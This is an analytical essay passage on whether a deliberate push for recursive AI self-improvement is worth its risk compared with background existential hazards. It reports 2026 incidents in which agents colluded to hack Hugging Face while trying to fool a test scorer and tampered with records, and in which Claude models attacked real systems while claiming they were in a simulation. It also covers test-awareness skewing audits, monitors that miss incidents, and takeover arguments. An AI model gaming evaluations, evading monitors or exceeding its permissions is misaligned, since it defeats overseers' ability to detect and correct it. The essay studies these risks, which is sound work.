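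Failures might also have a common cause. In the extreme case, the company's training method has a 1 percent chance of containing a flaw that spoils every handover, and otherwise no handover fails. Each handover is still 99 percent reliable, but the chance that all fifty succeed is now also 99 percent. The chain is safer, but repair is harder because the AI systems that check a successor may well have the same flaw. Two independent reviewers who each miss 10 percent of problems would together miss only 1 percent, whereas two copies of the same model might together miss nearly 10 percent.

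Models can inherit traits through data that looks harmless. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues told a model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on the numbers alone. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. Numbers written by a misaligned model also made another model trained on them misaligned, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with sinister associations. The effect disappeared when the two models had different base models, so a successor trained from scratch might not inherit traits this way. The experiments show that a flaw can pass to a successor unseen. But the researchers planted the traits on purpose and tested single handovers, so they didn't measure how often this would happen or whether flaws would build up over fifty rounds.

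Anthropic looked for biased reasoning, meaning interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing a task, in its released models since the Claude 4 series. It found that this flaw had generally become less common and that more alignment training reduced it further. People still directed most of the research during that period, so the decline is good evidence that people can correct a flaw from one model to the next, but much weaker evidence that an automated loop would.

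### When testing falls behind

Suppose a company tests each new model for three months. If progress speeds up tenfold, those three months contain two and a half years of progress at the old pace, and the company will have long since replaced the model by the time it has the results. Preparing safety measures presents the same problem. Clymer and colleagues estimate that most of the safety practices they consider necessary take more than two years to prepare. At tenfold speed, more than twenty years of progress would happen in that time.

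The jumps between models would also grow. If a company released a model every four months, each would be more than three years ahead of the last at today's rate of progress, so tests on one model would be a poor guide to the next. The company could keep the jumps small by releasing models ten times as often, but it would have only twelve days to test each one. Meanwhile, people would lose the skills they need to check the work because, as GovAI points out, they would be doing less of it. The disaster would be a system that could escape its developers' control before they knew it could.

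Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which is running a recursive self-improvement loop, shares this worry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that recursive self-improvement could advance faster than Anthropic's ability to understand and control its systems, and that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all." His argument for slowing down rests partly on an incident at a competitor.

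### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a computer-security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had accidentally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and they were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

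The incident is strong evidence that oversight can fail on a large scale and that agents' errors can be correlated. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active in the group during the main attack quickly joined in. If their judgements had been independent, many would probably have refused. A company relying on such agents to watch each other would have had very little protection.

The incident is much weaker evidence that AI systems want power. The agents were trying to pass a test, although some gave up their own chance of passing to help the others. They tampered with records of their actions, but to deceive the scorer rather than people. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and concentrated on a single week of activity, so they could not rule out worse behaviour later. Cotra, one of the investigators, feels that the incident is more than halfway from the cheating of six months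 earlier to a full AI takeover. That is hard to assess because nobody knows how difficult the rest of the way is. Amodei worries that an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Societies have recovered from disasters on that scale before.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated despite clear evidence that they weren't. When researchers re-ran parts of the episode with stronger hints that the targets were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often,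 but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and biased in their reasoning. It found no sign that they had pursued goals beyond the assigned task, cooperated with each other or tried to hide what they had done. A scan of about 481 million records found no other case as serious. But the company's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, and it did not find an incident from January until August. One of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to judge that nothing real was at stake.

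In a recreation of that scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time. This is the best recent example of developers correcting a fault between generations, although the recreation really was a simulation and the models may behave differently outside one. A 30 percent failure rate is also still high. If a model misbehaves 30 percent of the time instead of 80 but can do ten times as much damage, the expected harm almost quadruples. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic described an earlier model as both its best-aligned so far and probably its greatest alignment risk.

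Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of smaller incidents in which their models did things that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most caused no known harm. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many millions of tasks the models carried out in the same period.

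### Claude Mythos 5.2 and suspicious models

After these incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to the September *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic kept it at "low" for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

One of the November results makes such ratings harder to trust. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where the model treated a situation as a test and this influenced what it did. It found such cases in 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. The LessWrong user cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says little or nothing about how suspecting a test changes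 the model's behaviour.

A model can appear safer because it has become better at recognising tests. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model misbehaves 1 percent of the time when it suspects a test and 5 percent of the time otherwise. If it is suspicious in 43 percent of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is about 3.3 percent. If a later version has the same two rates but is suspicious in 90 percent of tests, the measured rate falls to 1.4 percent. The company would appear to have made the model more than twice as safe, although its behaviour in either situation had not changed. Suspicion could also make a model behave worse, as it did when Mythos 5 justified its attacks by insisting that everything was simulated.

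Anthropic's wider case for safety has a similar weakness. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe undetected misalignment, partly because of the company's experience with earlier models. The report lists sudden changes in ability and undetected test awareness as limitations. Experience with earlier models is reasonable evidence when each model resembles the last, but a successful push would make successive models less alike.

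Anthropic, the company running the push, also made its own decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's risk threshold for speeding up AI research. Mowshowitz rejects this conclusion because of METR's estimate of how much research at Anthropic had sped up. The estimate was for a different internal model, but he considers the two reasonably close in ability.

### Attacks that arrive before defences

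A push could lead to disaster even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI that can replace human researchers will compress decades of technological development into years or months. This could produce new weapons, and the danger would depend partly on whether defences against them arrived first.

In computer security, attackers and defenders can both work at AI speed, at least if defenders install patches promptly. Defenders are at a greater disadvantage in biology. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but GovAI points out that a virus copies and spreads itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines, transport them and give them to one person at a time.

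Suppose it takes ten years to design a dangerous pathogen, and a vaccine takes one year to design and another to make and deliver. Defenders who learn of the project halfway through still finish three years early. Now suppose AI makes all the design work ten times faster. The pathogen takes a year. The vaccine takes a little over a month to design but still a year to make and deliver, so defenders would be late even if they started on the same day as the attacker. They could prepare by building factories and stockpiling general protective equipment, but they would have to do so before knowing what the threat was.

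Present systems have reached the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. The company's September *System Card* judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind of weapon. The November tests of Mythos 5.2 had similar results. Graders estimated that expert teams using the model did in 16 hours what would have taken 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, but they rated no project above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is below the higher threshold but doubts that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden improvement.

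Even a terrible pandemic would probably leave many survivors, so it is more likely to cause mass death than an existential catastrophe. It might become existential if several engineered diseases spread at once, or if the survivors could not rebuild. The danger also depends on who has access to the most capable AI systems. A company could keep its own from the public, but then it alone would have them.

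### Power that nobody can check

A lead of three months is not worth much in most industries. Suppose that the leading AI company's research becomes ten times faster while its nearest rival continues at the old pace. After another three months, a lead of three months has grown to thirty, measured in progress at the old pace. (What the rival would do about this is a large part of the argument over racing.)

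Courts, legislatures, competitors and foreign governments can restrain powerful people only while nobody can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre them. GovAI describes several ways an intelligence explosion could remove these restraints. A state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and rivals who foresaw this might threaten to strike first. A group with secret access to the best systems could use them to persuade or manipulate key officials. In the longer run, AI could do the work of the soldiers and civil servants whose cooperation a would-be dictator needs. Coups often fail because soldiers refuse to fire on their own people, an order that AI systems might obey.

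If such a regime could make itself permanent, it would be an existential catastrophe. Better alignment would not prevent this and could make it easier, since a perfectly obedient system would be the ideal tool for seizing power. Developers could instead train their systems to obey the law even when their owners don't, but the owners would have to agree to it.

This is probably harder than it sounds. AI abilities spread to other companies, and systems may surpass people in mathematics or programming long before they do in politics and war, which would give institutions time to respond. Both protections weaken if one project starts a self-improvement loop that runs much faster than anyone else's.

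### The argument for near-certain doom

All of these routes lead to a disaster that might happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that one almost certainly would. Their argument comes down to roughly five premises about a superintelligence built with anything like present methods:

1. Developers train such a system rather than designing it part by part, so they cannot choose its goals precisely.
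2. Its goals will therefore differ from what they intended, by enough to matter a great deal.
3. It could achieve those goals best by taking resources that people need and by preventing people from interfering.
4. If it tried to do this, it would succeed.
5. People would not get a second attempt, because the first real test of their methods would come when the system was already able to defeat them.

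A superintelligent system could cause a catastrophe without hating anyone. In an early version of this argument, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010), such systems harvest all the available energy for their own purposes and leave too little to support human life. They might also imitate kindness until they were strong enough to stop. Yudkowsky and colleagues expected most systems to preserve their goals while rewriting themselves, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill. A system that began with the wrong goals would therefore keep them.

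The conclusion is nearly certain only if every premise is. If each of the five premises had a 90 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 59 percent.

The premise that training gives developers only imprecise control over a system's goals is largely correct. Anthropic had complete access to its own models and training data but could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. The company still reduced the problem, so developers do have some control.

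It is less clear how far the resulting goals would be from the intended ones. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that AI systems will be misaligned to some degree, but notes that even a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. He considers the classic examples of badly mistaken goals unrepresentative, because they mostly come from very simple systems. In one, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys and ignored the chests. Language models learn from text on almost every area of human life and understand what people mean much better. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, it refused for the right moral reasons.

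This is a fair reply to the worry that a machine would follow an instruction so literally that it caused a disaster. But it doesn't settle what a model would do, because models sometimes act against moral judgements they can state. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 found excuses to join in price-fixing in a business simulation after earlier calling the practice unethical. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also recognised that they were doing wrong.

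### Whether capable systems would seek power

Thorstad mainly disputes the premise about taking resources. It rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that things such as money, computing power and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal. He grants that power is useful, but objects that an agent will not always pursue what is useful to it, let alone by any means. Money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for doom depends on AI systems seeking so much power that humanity permanently loses its own.

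Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems would tend to seek power. The best-known theorem, by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), concerns an agent that moves between states and gets a reward in each. They shuffle the rewards among the states and count how often each action is best. If there are three final states, one of which is being switched off, and three different rewards, there are six ways to match them. Being switched off gets the highest reward in two, and the agent does better by staying on in the other four. With a hundred final states, staying on is better in 99 percent of the arrangements. In this sense, for most possible goals, an agent does better by keeping its options open and avoiding shutdown.

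Thorstad answers with a thought experiment in which the switched-off state is replaced by a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. The same way of counting now implies that most agents would choose to count sheep forever. If that is right, the danger has an easy solution. If it is wrong because a sensible agent would see little difference between those states, counting states is a poor way to predict behaviour. He also points out that an agent acts on the goals it has, regardless of what it would do if they were shuffled. Developers don't pick goals by shuffling either.

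These objections work against the theorem as a forecast, but they don't show that an AI would refrain from seeking power. Thorstad refrains from robbing banks because he cares about other people, and whether an AI would care is the point in dispute. The disagreement about power is therefore mostly about how far an AI's goals would be from the intended ones. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's more cautious version of the argument, which Thorstad also examines, requires only that some misaligned systems seek power on a large scale, and one such system in a long chain of successors might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

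### Whether people would get a second attempt

A superintelligence that already ran much of the economy would probably win a conflict with people. An early system might not, because it would depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, and physical experiments would take time however intelligent it was. It would therefore be most likely to win if people didn't notice the problem until late, so whether they would get a second attempt matters more than it first appears.

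Defenders of gradual progress expect developers to get many attempts, because weaker systems will misbehave first and people will find out in time to fix the cause before the next system. The incidents of 2026 fit this pattern fairly well, since they did limited damage, became public within weeks or months, and led to new monitors, new tests and apparently better behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that these fixes work on systems too weak to resist them, and that the first system strong enough to resist might give no reason to suspect it. Cotra fears that the Hugging Face incident may have been the last clear warning, because later groups of agents could be better at hiding what they do.

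Paul Christiano, an influential AI safety researcher, had long expected AI to develop relatively gradually and developers to make it safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term." His warning carries some weight because it goes against his earlier position, though a meaningful risk is still far from a near-certainty.

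AI might also do much of the work of making AI safe. The experiment in which Claude agents far outperformed two people on a problem about supervising stronger models is some evidence for this. If AI speeds up alignment research as much as it speeds up everything else, safety would keep up with faster progress. But as with Good's docile machine, the AI's advice might not be trustworthy. People can partly get around this by using weaker systems that they have more reason to trust, and by asking for results that are easy to check, such as a working attack on a proposed safeguard. It is much harder to check a claim that a system smarter than its judges will behave well in a situation nobody has tested.

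These replies make near-certainty of doom hard to defend. Developers have some influence over what their systems do, nobody has shown that most capable systems would seek total power, and at least some mistakes have been survivable. But correcting mistakes takes time, and a faster loop leaves less time for it. The argument for doom therefore applies better to a rapid push than to the slow course its critics usually have in mind.

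### Whether planning makes the danger worse

A planned intelligence explosion has an advantage over an unplanned one because the project can prepare before it starts, for example by isolating its computers, hiring people to look for sabotage and deciding what results would make it stop. GovAI argues that governments must also prepare in advance, because an explosion would outpace normal policymaking. A company that drifts into an explosion without deciding to start one has no agreed point at which to stop.

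A planned project can also slow down. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges 'Extreme Caution' With Pace of AI* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that the moment "calls for extreme caution." He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared safety standards. OpenAI is trying to build an automated AI researcher, so it could choose to slow down, but it might not if a rival were close behind.

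A deliberate push for a Singularity would remove delays that slow companies drifting towards one, such as waiting for computing power, hiring staff or having engineers read AI-written code. The people running a deliberate project will treat these delays as obstacles, but some of them protect people by accident. Code review is a bottleneck at Anthropic, for example, but it also lets a person see what the AI has done. Delays also give legislators time to pass a law, other researchers time to find a fault, and the public time to object, provided they know what is happening. A general drift across many companies and products is easier for them to see than a single project, which can keep its best systems private.

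A better-prepared push could therefore be more dangerous than an unprepared drift. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that drifting has a 20 percent chance of producing a dangerously misaligned system, but is slow enough for people to catch and correct half of those failures. The risk of catastrophe is then 10 percent. A careful push lowers the chance of producing such a system to 15 percent, but moves so fast that people catch and correct only a fifth of the failures, so the risk is 12 percent. The planners would have to lower the chance of producing a misaligned system to 12.5 percent just to match the risk from drifting.

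## Threats to humanity that continue if nobody tries

If nobody tried to trigger a Singularity, humanity would avoid the dangers of trying but would still face other threats. Nuclear-armed states could go to war, somebody could release an engineered disease, and people could misuse the AI they already have. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, rather than to Russian roulette, where anyone who declines to play is safe. He is mostly concerned with deaths from ageing and disease, but he also expects the existential risk from other technologies to grow.

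Halting AI progress would not remove the danger from existing AI. The economist Li Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that a model's state hazard continues for as long as people use it, even if nobody trains a stronger one. A halt can also lead people to harmful alternatives. The essay *Safe Stasis Fallacy* gives the example of the campaign against nuclear power. Demand for energy kept growing, so delaying nuclear plants meant burning more coal.

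A small yearly risk becomes large if it lasts long enough. If the chance of catastrophe is h every year, then:

chance of surviving n years = (1 − h)^n ≈ e^(−hn)

If the hazard is constant at 0.1 percent a year, humanity has about a 90 percent chance of surviving a century and a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand years. At 1 percent a year, the chance of surviving a century is 37 percent. Any constant hazard eventually makes survival very unlikely, though this may take a long time. At 0.01 percent a year, humanity would have an even chance of lasting almost 7,000 years. If the hazard changes over time, the chance of survival depends on the sum of the yearly hazards.

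### How large the yearly hazard is

Researchers have good evidence only about natural dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) reports an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that the natural hazard is below 1 in 870,000 a year. The estimate draws on the record of past natural disasters and on how long mammal species typically survive. There is no comparable record for nuclear weapons or engineered diseases, so estimates of those hazards depend on judgement.

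Toby Ord made the best-known estimates in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 6, including 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*). His figure for nuclear war was 1 in 1,000. These are personal judgements, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that they are only meant "to show the right order of magnitude."

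Most of the 1 in 10 risk from AI doesn't belong in the background hazard, because it comes from building the kind of system that a deliberate attempt at a Singularity would build. If the other risks are independent of it, they add up to about 7 percent over the century, or 0.08 percent a year. That is an average over a century of technological change, and the hazard today may be lower because much of the danger from engineered pandemics depends on biotechnology that few people can use yet.

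The largest forecasting exercise on the subject is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts on various threats and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions up to about two years ahead. Participants explained their forecasts and tried to change each other's minds, and the organisers paid bonuses for persuasive arguments. The median expert gave a 6 percent chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1 percent, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 20 and 9 percent.

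The superforecasters' median estimates of extinction by 2100 were 0.38 percent from AI, 0.074 percent from nuclear war and 0.01 percent from engineered pathogens. They considered nuclear war about seven times as likely as an engineered pandemic to wipe out humanity, whereas Ord thought engineered pandemics were about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war. Ord's figures include catastrophes that people survive, but that is unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

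| Estimate | As stated | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Natural hazards | below 1 in 870,000 a year | below 0.0002% |
| Superforecasters, after subtracting AI | about 0.6% by 2100 | 0.008% |
| Ord, after removing AI | about 7% in a century | 0.08% |
| Experts in the tournament, AI included | 6% by 2100 | 0.08% |

The superforecasters' row is only an estimate because subtracting one median from another doesn't give an exact result. The experts' figure overstates the background risk because it includes the risk of building superintelligence.

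*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views through discussion over four months. The experts may have been unusually worried to begin with. About 42 percent of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about existential risk is common, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters. Accuracy so far doesn't show which group to trust, because the two did about equally well overall on the 38 short-term tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

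In a related survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds rather than percentages. An institute employee commented that the tournament's participants were probably less susceptible to this effect, but nobody had tested this. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* concludes that none of the combined forecasts looks reliable, even for dangers other than AI. A background risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year fits the better-known estimates, but the true figure could easily lie outside that range.

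These risks also change over time. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk given around 2024, Ord lowered his assessment of climate risk because emissions were well below the worst projections and scientists had ruled out some of the most extreme warming. He thought nuclear risk had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in early 2026, and the donor behind about 45 percent of funding for work on nuclear peace had withdrawn. But he knew of no scientific account of how an all-out war with existing arsenals would cause extinction. The superforecasters also distinguished catastrophe from extinction, giving a nuclear catastrophe a 4 percent chance by 2100, more than fifty times their figure for extinction by nuclear war.

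AI has already made biological threats worse. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American policy group, write that today's models can design working viral genomes and do much better than human virologists on questions about laboratory methods. They worry mainly about more capable future models, but stopping AI development now would not take these abilities away from anyone who already has them.

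### The time of perils

Anyone who expects humanity to have a long future has to believe that the yearly hazard will eventually fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan, the philosopher Derek Parfit and Ord have all held a version of this view, in which humanity is passing through a "time of perils" when it can destroy itself but has not yet learned to protect itself. If they are right, getting through this period quickly might be safer than lingering in it.

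Philip Trammell, an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, an investor who once worked at OpenAI, have turned this idea into a mathematical model. In its simplest form, the yearly hazard depends only on how advanced technology is. Each level's contribution to the total hazard is its yearly hazard multiplied by the number of years people spend at that level. Faster progress shortens the time at every level, so the total falls, even if the world reaches some dangerous levels sooner.

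As an invented example, suppose the hazard is 0.1 percent a year for fifty years, then 0.3 percent for another fifty, and then zero. The yearly hazards add up to 0.2, so the total risk is about 18 percent. If progress goes twice as fast, each period lasts 25 years and the total risk is about 9.5 percent. Faster progress halves the time at risk, but someone living through it would see the yearly hazard triple after 25 years instead of fifty and might conclude that it had made the world more dangerous.

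Stagnation looks bad in this model because the hazard never disappears. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine setting technology back to 1924. The yearly hazard might fall, but people would face the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again. If technology were set back often enough, one of the repeats would presumably end in disaster.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the hazard can eventually fall because safety is a luxury. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they become willing to give up more for protection. In their model, the hazard first rises with technology and then falls as people spend more on safety. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely in the model only if the value of extra consumption declines quickly enough as people get richer. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological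 Risk* (2023) describes an earlier version by Aschenbrenner, in which growth can raise the yearly danger but still be worth it because it makes people rich enough to invest heavily in safety sooner.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate a world where the risk of existential catastrophe is 0.1 percent a year today, a figure the economist Nicholas Stern made familiar in 2007. The annual risk rises for about 25 years and then declines, and humanity has about a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. Leaping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance to about 65.7 percent, because it skips ten years that together carry about a 1.1 percent chance of catastrophe.

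This gain is small compared with the risks people attribute to a push. A one-off risk of 1.1 percent would cancel it. On the same figures, a push with a 10 percent risk would have to skip at least 57 years of ordinary progress to break even. A push that ended the time of perils at once would gain far more, but it would have to make the world safe as well as advanced.

### When going faster would not help

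The model's main result covers only state hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore also consider step hazard, which they call "transition risk". They find that the effect of going faster depends largely on whether the added speed makes each step more dangerous.

A simple version has both kinds of hazard. Let v be the speed of progress, with today's speed equal to 1, s the yearly state hazard, and c the step hazard of one year's progress at today's speed. If the step hazard grows in proportion to speed, then:

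hazard for each year's worth of progress = s/v + c × v

Suppose the background hazard, s, is 0.1 percent a year and the hazard from progress itself, c, is 0.05 percent at today's speed. Each year's worth of progress then carries a total hazard of 0.15 percent. The safest speed is √(s/c), or about 1.4 times today's, which lowers the hazard to 0.14 percent. At ten times today's speed, the hazard is 0.51 percent, more than three times the present level. Background danger can therefore justify speeding up a little without justifying an intelligence explosion.

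In the newest version of the model, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is usually above zero and may easily be high. A rate above zero could still be slower than today's. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, goes much further and says that freezing progress in a dangerous world "mathematically guarantees eventual catastrophe." This is true if the freeze is permanent and the hazard never falls, but the catastrophe could be thousands of years away, and it doesn't follow that a ten-year pause would be dangerous.

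The hazard could also become much higher than it is now. A participant in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, an online discussion of the model, suggested that if people were at the foot of a tall "risk mountain", it might be better to stay there than to climb. In the example above, remaining at 0.1 percent a year would be safer than ordinary progress for the first two hundred years. Progress would be safer over a longer period, provided the far side of the mountain was safe.

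The model also assumes that all technologies speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which protective measures improve only as time passes, while dangerous technology can advance faster. Humanity may survive if technology grows slowly enough for protection to outpace it, but if technology grows too fast, the hazards keep accumulating and catastrophe becomes certain. A push for superintelligence would probably be unbalanced in this way, because AI can write software much faster than governments can negotiate treaties or build vaccine factories.

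Sensible government can correct some of this imbalance. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model, a planner always weighs consumption against safety correctly, so faster growth leads to stricter protection. But other researchers have argued that actual spending on existential safety is far below what even short-sighted governments should choose. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result. They also say their result is no argument against regulating dangerous technology, since faster growth helps in their model partly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

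### AI as a guard, and the order of technologies

Superintelligence differs from most dangerous technologies in that it might also protect people from the others. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) that a well-made AI could help people guard against dangers from biotechnology or nanotechnology, whereas solving those problems would not solve the problem of AI. The argument depends on the AI being well made. By then, Yudkowsky had stopped taking that for granted and had given up his plan for a rapid push.

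Yudkowsky thought that people had little power to stop technologies but some power to choose which came first. One group can speed up a helpful technology alone, but slowing a dangerous one takes the cooperation of most of the people who could build it, and stopping it takes nearly all of them. He was also sceptical of relying on defences against each new weapon, because attacking usually takes less sophistication than defending. The order could also matter for AI, because advanced nanotechnology might provide enormous computing power if it came first, which would make AI easier to build without making it easier to build safely.

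Suppose that superintelligence carries a one-off risk of 10 percent and some other new technology a one-off risk of 5 percent. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it protects people from the other technology, so the total risk is 10 percent. If the other technology comes first, people face both risks, for a total of 14.5 percent. But that order also leaves more time to prepare for superintelligence. If the extra time cuts its risk to 5 percent, the total falls to about 9.8 percent, and waiting becomes slightly better. The order of arrival is therefore a reason to push for superintelligence only if a later attempt would not be much safer.

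Bostrom suggests that aligned superintelligence could predict the results of major decisions, help countries avoid wars and counter new bioweapons. This is plausible, but governments might ignore its advice. Leaders have started wars against good advice, and two hostile states might each have an excellent AI adviser helping them try to win. An AI could reliably prevent nuclear war only if it could stop governments from launching their weapons. Whoever controlled such an AI would have power over every government, and if nobody controlled it, humanity would have given up control of its future. Either outcome could become an existential catastrophe.

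An AI might protect people without ruling them, for example by finding better ways to detect missiles or treat diseases. These methods would probably reduce the existing threats but not remove them, and some might not require superintelligence.

### Cheaper protection

Several defences against pandemics already exist. Ord recommends sequencing all the genetic material in samples from patients, waste water or airport air, which could reveal an unknown disease before anyone recognises an outbreak. Better ventilation and filters would remove germs from indoor air, and some kinds of ultraviolet light may kill them without harming people. These measures work against both natural and engineered diseases, require little change in people's behaviour and prevent colds and flu. Unlike many advances in biology, they give attackers almost no help.

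Governments and donors could also resume funding arms control, or tighten the rules for laboratories that make pathogens more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that supporting vaccines while discouraging technology for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. They cite Ord's estimate that the world spent only about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, though they think this leaves out a lot of relevant spending. With so little money spent, some of the cheapest improvements have probably not been made yet.

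Narrower AI could also provide some of the protection that people want from superintelligence. Fist and Khan propose that if automated AI research becomes too dangerous, governments should encourage companies to move computing power and staff into biological and computer defence, safer models and applied tools such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

A supporter of a push for a Singularity could reply that governments have had these options for years and have mostly neglected them. Ord expected governments to spend much more on biological defence after Covid and was disappointed by how little they did, especially in the United States. This neglect weakens the case for relying on cheap measures, but it is also a reason to doubt that governments would act on a superintelligence's advice. They would have to pay for the factories and agree to the inspections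 it recommended, unless the superintelligence could act without them.

### More danger along the way

Trying to trigger a Singularity could increase the existing threats to humanity before it reduced them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the technological progress of the century after 1925 happening in ten years. There would be more than one nuclear close call a year on average. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have twenty minutes to decide how to respond to a Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that they would have taken a much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours.

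Events would speed up, but people would still need as much time to think and talk, so the effect would be something like a normal century in which everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers could help, but new weapons might arrive before anyone had an adviser that was both superintelligent and trustworthy.

### How much background hazard would justify a 10 percent risk

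Suppose that a push carries a one-off existential risk of 10 percent and that the alternative is a world that never builds superintelligence. If the push would otherwise remove a share f of a constant background hazard h, then over n years it lowers the total risk if

f × h × n > −ln(0.9) ≈ 0.105

| Years counted | Hazard needed if a push removes all of it | Hazard needed if it removes half |
|---|---|---|
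| 20 | 0.53% a year | 1.05% a year |
| 50 | 0.21% | 0.42% |
| 100 | 0.11% | 0.21% |
| 500 | 0.02% | 0.04% |

At Ord's estimate of the hazard without AI, about 0.08 percent a year, the push would not quite break even within a century. It would take about 140 years if it removed the whole hazard, and about 270 if it removed half. On the superforecasters' estimate, breaking even would take about 1,300 years even if the push removed the whole hazard. At 1 percent a year, which a believer in imminent nanotechnological war might have estimated in 1999, it would take only about eleven years.

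If cheaper defences are available, the background hazard must be higher to justify the push, because only the hazard it removes beyond what they would remove counts in its favour. Suppose superintelligence would remove 80 percent of the hazard and ordinary measures would remove 50 percent. The push then removes only an extra 30 percent, and the background hazard has to be about 0.35 percent a year to justify it over a century. If the push also adds 1 percentage point of danger a year for five years from other weapons and wars, the required hazard rises to about 0.52 percent a year, more than six times Ord's figure.

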